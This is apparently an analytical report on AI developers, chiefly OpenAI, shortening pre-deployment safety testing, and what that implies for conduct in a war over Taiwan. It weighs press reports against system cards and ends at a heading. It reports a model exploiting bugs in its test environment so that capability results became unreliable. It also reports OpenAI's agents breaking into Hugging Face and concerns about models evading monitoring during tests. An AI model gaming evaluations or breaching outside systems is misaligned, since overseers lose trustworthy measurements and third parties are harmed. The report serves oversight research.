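# Shortened safety testing at AI developers in peacetime as a guide to their conduct in a war over Taiwan

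## What pre-deployment testing is and what the reports are asked to predict

Pre-deployment testing is the checks an AI developer runs on a new model before releasing it to users. The checks matter most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Testers look for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. They try to trick the model into helping with such things, and they also check whether it misbehaves on its own, such as by giving false accounts of its work.

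Since 2024, journalists and company insiders have reported that developers, above all OpenAI, cut the time for pre-deployment testing so that they could release models sooner. If companies hurry when the main thing at stake is market share, they would plausibly hurry more if the United States and China were at war over Taiwan. But that is a prediction about how companies would behave under quite different pressures, and the evidence for it is of very different quality from the evidence for what they do now.

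### From training to release

Testing procedures differ among developers. This paragraph describes OpenAI's because most of the press reports concern OpenAI and the company has described its procedure in several documents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the model trains and runs in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when it goes to outside customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Internal use is easy to overlook because a model the public has never heard of can do consequential work inside a company. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI added a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and the model had to pass it before employees could use it.

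The tests for dangerous abilities follow a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which test results call for which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research, with two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". For biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one. Every model that falls under the framework goes through automated tests that approximate these abilities, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. When the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, wants more evidence, OpenAI carries out slower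 "deep dives", which include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and outside assessments. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools they can give it, because a determined attacker would try to remove the refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Developers facing a deadline can speed up automated tests by running them on more computers, but a laboratory study still takes as long as the cells take to grow.

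Red teaming is a separate exercise in which people attack a particular safeguard to see how hard it is to get past, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contrasts this with expert probing, in which specialists such as biologists work through their own scenarios on a model that answers any request, then score how far a beginner could have got with its help. Probing shows how much harm the model could enable if its safeguards failed. A company could do a lot of either kind of testing and very little of the other.

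Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also given outside groups early checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is finished. These groups sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. One of them is METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, measured in skilled human time, a model can complete half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning text, but still could not give a figure it trusted. The model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. More time with the same tasks would have done little to settle which figure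 to believe. METR added that a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether models are just getting better at evading monitoring, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

After testing, staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision, so the executives who answer for the launch date also make the final decision on whether the model is ready. The process can still constrain the company. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, put Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the company's first model there, and accepted that it needed stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*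 (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI set about revising its safety framework after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

At release the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. System cards vary a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. *EvalCards* (2025) found that the release announcement for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned an internal safety review without giving the evidence a reader would need to judge it. A card with little detail may therefore mean that the company did little testing, or that it tested thoroughly and described the work badly.

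### What "testing time" can mean

Testing time most plainly means the testing window, the calendar time between testers' first access to a model and its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that some outside evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which the Georgetown research centre CSET notes is voluntary, gives at least 20 business days as the right period for most tests. It lists computing budgets, staffing and engineering support separately, which is sensible because a long window is of little use to two people with little computing power.

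Testing can also be measured in staff hours. Charnock and colleagues equate longer access with more expert hours, but this assumes constant staffing, and in practice staffing varies widely. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to send six people for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is 24 person-months, or two years of work for one evaluator.

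Computing power can replace some of those hours. OpenAI cited its faster pace of releases as a reason for relying on automated tests. When reports of shortened testing appeared in 2025, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. He may well be right, but an outsider who knows only how long the testing lasted cannot tell.

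A testing window can also shrink because testers cover fewer risks or have already covered them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation of the public as one of four risks, but OpenAI expects to handle much of it by monitoring after release instead of testing before it. This saves time before launch without speeding up any test. A short test of a minor update is not a sign of haste, because testers can reuse earlier findings. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had already examined, and could rely on those findings.

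A final ambiguity is which version of the model the testers had. Developers often keep training a model while others test it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it may change significantly during a 20-day window, so that evaluators describe a version the public never uses. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting template, includes a question about this. A developer can give testers more time by starting with a less finished checkpoint or by delaying the release. Critics who object to both short windows and unfinished checkpoints are in effect asking for later releases, which may be justified.

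An invented case shows how far these measures can come apart. Suppose a developer releases one model in spring and another in autumn:

| | Spring model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | 20 business days | 10 business days |
| Testers, working 8 hours a day | 6 | 15 |
| Staff hours | 960 | 1,200 |
| Automated test runs | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Risk areas covered | 3 | 4 |
| Days spent on the final checkpoint | 8 | 2 |

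A journalist who writes that the company halved its testing time and a spokesperson who replies that it tested more than ever are both correct, but both leave out that the final version got a quarter of the attention it got in spring.

The extra hours in autumn also don't fully make up for the lost days. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. If an unexpected result appears on the ninth day of ten, fifteen people have one day to explain it, and most of them can't help. A halved window is therefore some evidence that testing got worse even where the total work went up, and the tests affected are the ones that catch surprises.

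### From a press report to a wartime forecast

Using newspaper reports to forecast how AI developers would act in a war requires two inferences. First, we must infer from the reports whether developers knowingly accepted weaker testing in peacetime to release sooner. Then we must infer whether companies that did so would behave the same way, or worse, in a war.

Inferring a developer's peacetime conduct from these reports can go wrong in several ways. An insider may know about one team's deadline and nothing about the rest. Unhappy staff talk to reporters more than contented ones do. The testing window may have shrunk for any of the harmless reasons above. Companies also change. OpenAI and California's attorney general, who both have an interest in being believed, describe the company differently. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new requirements slow its releases. The attorney general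 alleged in a lawsuit, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes, that the company's culture puts rapid development ahead of safety.

The inference from peacetime to wartime conduct is harder to check. Let *c* be the probability that developers gave up real testing for speed in peacetime, *a* the probability that they would cut testing in a war if they had done so in peacetime, and *b* the probability that they would cut it in a war if they had not. The probability of wartime cuts is then *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. If new reports bear on war only through what they show about peacetime conduct, they change this probability by the change in *c* multiplied by (*a* − *b*).

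Suppose, with made-up numbers, that good reporting raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.9, while *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6. The forecast rises only from 0.70 to 0.78, despite the strong evidence, because in this example war pushes even careful companies to cut corners. The reports improve the forecast only to the extent that peacetime habits still affect what companies do in war. If those habits made no difference, *a* and *b* would be equal and the reports would add nothing, however accurate they were and however likely the cuts.

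One prediction is that a war would shorten testing further. On this view, developers hurry because their rivals do, and a war turns a rival's lead from a commercial problem into a military one. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival. A government at war might prefer that such changes not be announced.

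Another prediction is that testing stays about the same. Competition may already have shortened it as much as companies are willing to risk, given the damage a public failure would do to them. If most of the remaining testing is automated, cutting it would also save little time.

The prediction that seems to get the least attention is that war would lengthen some tests and eliminate others. A defence ministry that buys a model wants to know whether it works reliably, whether an enemy can sabotage it and whether spies can steal it. It has less reason to care whether a member of the public could get weapons advice from a model the public will never use. Total testing could then rise while the checks that protect outsiders disappear. Reports on how long testing lasted would be nearly useless for detecting this, since they seldom specify which tests were dropped.

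A war over Taiwan would threaten AI developers' supply of chips and make governments far more demanding customers, a combination few other conflicts would produce. Factories in Taiwan, chiefly those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make most of the world's most advanced AI chips. If a war cut off that supply, testers would compete for scarce computing power with the teams that train models and the customers who use them. Governments would also have their own delivery dates and firm views on which risks are worth taking.

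China would be a party to the war too, but there is very little public information about Chinese developers. The leaks, the lawsuit and most of the published frameworks are American, and the outside evaluators are mostly American or British. Nobody can tell from these sources how long DeepSeek or Alibaba tests a model in peacetime, let alone in a war. This gap also weakens forecasts about American companies, because their pace depends partly on how fast they think Chinese companies are moving, and they may have little evidence for that.

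## What insiders and journalists reported, 2024 to 2026

Most of the insider evidence that AI developers hurried their safety tests comes from four news stories, all about OpenAI, published by the Washington Post in July 2024, the Financial Times in April 2025, Wired in August 2026 and the New York Times in September 2026. OpenAI may hurry its tests more than its rivals do, or it may have more reporters watching it and more former employees willing to talk.

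### Testing time: GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Its main sources were three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a launch party.

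A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week. He thought that was enough time to complete them, but he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

He also described how the team had prepared. In April he told company leaders, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, that the schedule would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

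This makes the episode look less careless than the party does. Money and rehearsals can help run tests faster, but they do much less to help a panel interpret the results. The fallback had a similar weakness, because it would have helped only if someone had recognised an alarming result within the week.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allocate more time in future. So the week applies only to the tests for catastrophic risk, and the story gives no duration for the others.

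Fortune (2024) later reported, also from unnamed sources, that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o. The two-day difference from the earlier report matters little here, and the two outlets may have counted from different starting points. Some of Fortune's sources could easily have been the same people who spoke for the earlier report, so its story adds less confirmation than it seems to.

Retellings of the Post's story left out some facts in OpenAI's favour. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) did not mention the fallback plan. It mentioned the "dry runs" alongside the short time the advisory group had, so a reader could take them for another sign of haste. The Post had described them as rehearsals that let testers start as soon as the model arrived.

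The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* offered two explanations for the rush. Either OpenAI was accepting risks to society for commercial gain, or its managers thought that people exaggerated the dangers of current models. The Post's reporting fits a milder version of the second, since many of the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass. We can therefore learn only so much about the company's conduct from the episode, because a company with the bad habit of rushing tests it expects a model to pass might still slow down for a model it found frightening.

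Nine months later the Financial Times made a broader claim, based on more sources. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a ZDNET article, described the sources as eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers. It said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get "several months". Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) described them more loosely, as eight people familiar with the matter. A tester knows first-hand how long the work lasted, but someone familiar with the matter may only have heard about it from others.

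The model was o3, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compared its few days of testing with GPT-4's six months. The people involved told the Financial Times that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also reported that a current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" because the models were growing more capable, and that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

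The eight sources included both insiders and outsiders, who may have counted testing time from different days. An outside group that gets a model four days before release can truthfully say it had four days, even if OpenAI's own staff had spent a month on the same model. The complaints about resources and biological tests are harder to explain this way, because they concern the quality of the work.

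Testers often worked on earlier checkpoints instead of the final models, according to Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short summary on a personal website. This would be thin evidence on its own, but part of OpenAI's defence, as City AM reported it, was that it tested "near final" models. Both sides therefore seem to agree that the tested version could differ from the released one, and disagree about how much this matters. That depends on how much the model changed in between, which neither account includes.

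OpenAI's other replies were more general. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, pointed to automated testing. A spokesperson told Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the talk of reduced testing was not "very fair". The spokesperson also referred Lovely to a new edition of the Preparedness Framework, published that day. None of these replies included the number of days testers had for o3, which would have rebutted the story most directly.

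The new edition partly supported the critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see the update, but pointed out that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned (trained further) to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Testing those versions gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do with a model. Making them takes time, so dropping the promise would have shortened testing, though Adler's remark does not show that OpenAI dropped it to save time.

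### Pressure and monitoring: the accounts from 2026

A Wired report in August 2026 quoted current and former OpenAI staff describing pressure to ship products. Pressure is harder to check than the number of days spent on testing. A company can run every test under pressure or drop one without it, so the report is better evidence about the mood inside OpenAI than about how any particular model was tested.

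It did come after many of the people responsible for safety had left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), citing Wired, listed the exits of Heidecke; Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, had left in July. These departures fit Wired's account, but OpenAI was also replacing commercial executives before a planned stock-market listing, so they may have had other causes.

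Also in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported the company's reply that the team still existed. In April 2025 a spokesperson had told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Under such an arrangement, an employee might honestly say that the team was gone while a manager might honestly say that its work continued. A reader could not learn from either statement how many people still ran the tests.

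In the New York Times story *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

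The reporters had seen messages in which the employees raised their worries, so the evidence for these warnings does not depend on anyone's memory. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures depends on the employees' word. The article does not say whether the reporters read the executives' reply or only heard about it. That reply is the most important part of the story for forecasting how managers behave under pressure.

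OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, according to the full text that DT Next reprinted. He said OpenAI kept evolving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some AI development. He did not deny the email exchange in that reply. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already acknowledged, in its technical report on the breach, that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

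Much of the Times article is about OpenAI's security. Researchers at the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, first called their efforts "pretty sad", then apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group found a bug that could expose a user's ChatGPT history, and its report made no progress until one of the researchers contacted people he knew at the company. These episodes suggest that OpenAI was slow to act on security warnings, but they add no evidence about how well it tested its models.

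### A release date fixed in advance

In the accounts of both GPT-4o and the 2026 emails, leaders choose a release date and testers get the time left after training finishes. If training runs two weeks late and the launch date holds, testers lose two weeks, even though nobody decided to test less. GPT-4o's testers planned around this, hoping to have "all systems go the moment we have the model", in the representative's words. The o3 sources emphasized competition more than a particular date, but a company racing its rivals will find any date hard to move.

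William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, gave a similar account in a podcast interview that the Post quoted, describing "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left in February 2024, before the GPT-4o launch, so he was describing earlier products, and the practice may predate GPT-4o.

This mechanism also suggests that whether test results can change a launch matters more than how many days a developer spends testing. A company that tests for a week but delays the launch when a test fails has a better safeguard than one that tests for two months and launches on schedule whatever the results. OpenAI's fallback for GPT-4o fell somewhere between the two, because a bad result would have changed which model it released but not the release date. The sources do not report any alarming test results, so the fallback was apparently never needed.

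The sources in the stories about GPT-4o and o3 feared that, after release, a member of the public might get dangerous help from a model that testers had examined too briefly. A longer testing window would have helped with that. In 2026, the two employees who wrote the emails feared what models might do during the tests themselves. An extra month of testing with the same weak monitoring would have given the models another month in which to misbehave unobserved. The employees called for better monitoring, and a delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build that monitoring.

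Of the four stories about haste at OpenAI, two are about testing windows, one is about staff under pressure and one is about monitoring. Together they make it more likely that managers put release dates first, but the two later stories provide almost no evidence about whether testing windows kept shrinking after April 2025.

### Who speaks, and what they can see

Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, with good reason, but readers cannot check their jobs, their grudges or whether two newspapers spoke to the same person. Frenkel and colleagues' article carried the Times's standard note that the paper shields a source only when the information is newsworthy and credible. The article also disclosed that the paper has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The lawsuit is a reason to notice which details the paper chose, though not a reason to think the emails are false.

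Some sources have interests of their own. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, it relied on memos by Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. In 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, then changed his mind. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Both men knew the company well and had reasons to think badly of how Altman ran it. The memos and notes can still be accurate, especially where the two men recorded events at the time, but they probably contain the worst of what the men saw.

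The preparedness representative had an incentive to make the GPT-4o tests sound orderly, but he still called them squeezed. An admission against a witness's own side deserves more weight than a critic's accusation, so the one-week testing period is among the best-supported facts in the four accounts.

Even honest insiders may see only part of the company. A former employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Such an employee could easily believe that a test never happened when another team had run it. Staff who would have complained about a skipped test might also never learn that it was skipped.

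Agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Eight people who worked on the same launch and discussed the same frustrations are not eight independent observers. Some people are also quoted in more than one story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a persistent critic, appears in City AM's account of the o3 story and again in the Times, where he called the security failures partly specific to OpenAI and added that other companies were not much better. A petition asking the US government to pace AI development, signed by 394 OpenAI employees, is better evidence that the worry had spread. But it concerns the speed of the whole field, and a person could sign it while thinking OpenAI's tests were fine.

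Documents avoid some of these problems because people wrote them before they knew how events would turn out. The two employees' emails predate the Hugging Face breach, so hindsight cannot have affected what they said. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a story about a different dispute by the journalist behind Obsolete, also relies on written evidence, in this case internal Slack messages. As its title suggests, staff sometimes win such arguments. But hindsight still affects which documents reach reporters. Large companies receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and people are unlikely to leak emails about those. The two emails show that executives received a warning about monitoring, but not how many other warnings they had received that month or how they had answered them.

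David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its safeguards after problems appear, and that this "guarantees periodic failures". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that he had considered staying to press for change but found this next to impossible because things moved so fast. His complaint is more about OpenAI's method than the length of its tests, and he would presumably object to the method even if every model got three months of testing. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

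The releases that drew no complaints are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI released many models between GPT-4o and the autumn of 2026, and the two stories about testing time name only two of them. Testers of the others may have had enough time, or they may have had too little and nobody said so publicly.

Staff had strong reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman about clauses in OpenAI's contracts under which departing employees who criticised the company would lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That stake could be worth a great deal. Confidentiality agreements also made complaints vaguer. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described an open letter of June 2024 in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind accused OpenAI of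 recklessness but offered few details. The Post's story a month later was much more useful because it contained claims that OpenAI could confirm or deny, such as those about the single week and the party.

Speaking out may have become riskier since. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly until then, but that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quoted the company's claim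 that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. Whoever is right, other employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs, so if leaks about testing become rarer in the next few years, fear will be as good an explanation as better testing.

Departures, by contrast, could increase the number of complaints even if testing stayed the same, because each wave adds former employees who can talk to reporters, and many of them are critics. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024, some because they disagreed with how the company treated safety. Other former employees are satisfied. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* recounted the reflections of Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left and who said that many of his colleagues worked on safety and that most of this work went unpublished. He also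 described a small team building a coding product in a seven-week sprint, so he saw the same speed as the critics did but seems to have minded it less.

### How far one report should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers rushed the testing of 100 out of 200 model releases. Insiders complain to a newspaper about 30 of the rushed releases and about 10 of the others, where people were unhappy for other reasons. A story is then three times as likely when testing was rushed, and 30 of the 40 releases that produce a story were rushed. A reader who began with a 50% probability that a release's testing was rushed should move to 75% after reading a story about it.

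The other 160 releases produce no story, and 70 of them were rushed. The absence of a story therefore lowers the probability that a release was rushed only from 50% to about 44%. For the same reason, the lack of complaints about other OpenAI models is only weak evidence that their testing was not rushed.

Changing the assumptions about the sources moves the answer a good deal:

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio (rushed : not rushed) | Probability that testing was rushed |
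|---|---|---|
| One story | 3 | 75% |
| Two stories from independent sources | 9 | 90% |
| Two stories, the second mostly from the same people | 3.6 | 78% |
| One story, from staff who complain almost as often about unhurried tests | 1.5 | 60% |
| No story | 0.78 | 44% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if testing was rushed than if it was not. The ratios of independent stories are multiplied, which gives the 9. A second story that comes mostly from the same people as the first adds little, so the table gives it a ratio of 1.2.

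For GPT-4o, a ratio of 3 is too low for the claim that the testing week was tight, because OpenAI's own representative conceded that. For the claim that the company knowingly accepted weaker tests, 3 may be about right or even too high, given the rehearsals, the fallback and the staff who expected the model to pass. The o3 story has more witnesses and a broader complaint, but the company made no comparable admission. It supports the view that testing got worse, though less firmly than its headline implied. Two named models are a small sample of OpenAI's usual practice, and reporters did not choose them at random. These accounts mention other developers only in passing, as when Obsolete complained about Google's missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

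These reports bear on *c*, the probability that developers gave up real testing for speed in peacetime, but not on *a* and *b*, which concern what developers would do in a war. With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, as in the earlier example, raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the forecast of wartime cuts from 0.70 to 0.75. Even if more insider accounts raised *c* to 1, the forecast would reach only 0.80. Raising it further would require evidence that peacetime habits carry over into war, which the insiders can't supply. They describe managers who wanted to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI and were working to dates their own company had chosen. None of the insiders had seen those managers work under wartime orders or with their supply of chips cut off.

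## What developers' and outside evaluators' own documents record

Developers and outside evaluators sometimes publish the dates of their tests, so a reader can check part of what insiders told reporters about testing time. These documents have biases too, since developers write their own system cards and evaluators work under confidentiality agreements. But publishing a false date would be risky when another organisation has its own record, and for some models both the developer and the evaluator have published their dates.

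### GPT-4o's week and its four months

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, nearly four months. This seems at first to contradict the insiders who described a single week of testing.

Both accounts can be true because they concern different tests. The week the insiders described was for the Preparedness Framework's tests for catastrophic risks. The red teamers concentrated on problems that came with speech, such as the model imitating a user's voice, although some were scientists who also tested what it could do in their fields. Ten people started on early checkpoints, 30 tried versions with the first safeguards, 65 worked on later checkpoints and release candidates, and 65 used the final candidates in a phone app. These groups add up to 170, so some people probably took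 part more than once.

Some of this access also came too late to affect the launch. OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May, and the red teaming went on for about six weeks afterwards. Perhaps ten weeks of outside red teaming took place before the release, and much of it covered a voice feature that was not yet available.

OpenAI gave no dates for the preparedness tests. It wrote that it ran them throughout training and finished with "a final sweep before model launch", which is consistent with a rushed final week. Some of the tests could easily be finished in a week, such as one in which the model made ten attempts at each of 172 hacking puzzles, which mostly takes computing power. But the test of whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions needed more than a week, because OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and followed up with them a week later. OpenAI published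 the card in August and may have done some of this work after the May launch. The card therefore describes what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o by August and provides little information about what it knew on launch day.

METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, assessed GPT-4o only after the text version was out, too late to stop that release. METR gave the model 86 tasks and found that it was not significantly better than GPT-4 at working autonomously. This result supports the employees who had expected the model to pass.

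### The recorded windows

The usual comparison is with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. TechBriefly (2025) repeated unnamed sources' recollection that they had six months to test it and found worrying abilities only after two months. These figures come from the same sources who complained about o3, so they are weaker evidence than a date in a system card. If they are right, a few weeks of testing would have missed those abilities. Later testers could work faster because they knew what to look for, but this helps only with dangers already seen.

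In the table, "no figure" marks a gap in the record, which is not evidence of a short window.

| Model and release date | Tester | Length of access | Version tested | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the press | About six months, from their own account | No figure | Worrying abilities appeared after two months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (text) | More than 100 red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | Early checkpoints to final candidates | Continued after the text launch |
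| GPT-4o | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week, from insiders and OpenAI's representative | The new model, just out of training | Little time to study results |
| GPT-4o | METR and Apollo Research | No figure | Text version | Began after the launch |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | "Quick experiments" |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Short time, simple tools |
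| o3 and o4-mini | US and UK government institutes | No figure | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | No figure |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR and others | No figure | Early checkpoints | No figure |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days, 12 of them with the final checkpoint | Early and final checkpoints | Possible bug; tests run again |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Early snapshot | See below |
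| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | No figure | No figure | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure | Final checkpoint | Cheating made results unreliable |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The GPT-4.5 figure is the best supported. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that METR had access for seven days, and METR wrote separately that it received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release.

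OpenAI and press sources seem to disagree about how long o3 was tested. In its April 16 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR's work "spanned 15 days", whereas TechBriefly's sources said that testing took less than a week. The most likely explanation is that they were counting from different versions. METR spent its 15 days on earlier checkpoints, while the tester who called the schedule reckless was working on the full version of o3, which presumably arrived later. If so, the press account was accurate about the final model but misleading about the testing as a whole.

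METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, is the most detailed of these records. METR got an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its results for the final model after this warning, which left two days before it sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14 and a week before it published the report on November 19. No one had decided to shorten the testing, but the bug took up most of the time.

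The EU's code of practice gives 20 working days as the right period for most tests. Fifteen calendar days contain 10 or 11 working days, about half that period, and the UK institute's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 are less than a sixth of it.

### How much a checkpoint can differ from the released model

In the dispute over o3's earlier checkpoints, OpenAI maintained that they were nearly identical to the final models, as The Decoder reported.

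OpenAI's other system cards show that two versions of a model can differ substantially. An early version of GPT-4o refused to identify people from their voices in 83% of the cases where it should have refused, and the released version did so in 98%. That change made the model safer, so judging it by the early version would have been too pessimistic.

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on tasks that a model would need to master before it could acquire resources on its own, such as setting up a server that runs another AI model. The version without safeguards completed 25% of them, and the version with safeguards completed 40%. OpenAI did not explain the difference. A tester who had only the version without safeguards would have underestimated what the released model could do.

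Neither figure is about o3, whose checkpoints may well have been as close to the final model as OpenAI claimed. But the number of days between two versions is a poor measure of whether they are nearly identical, which depends on their scores on the same tests.

### What the evaluators said about their access

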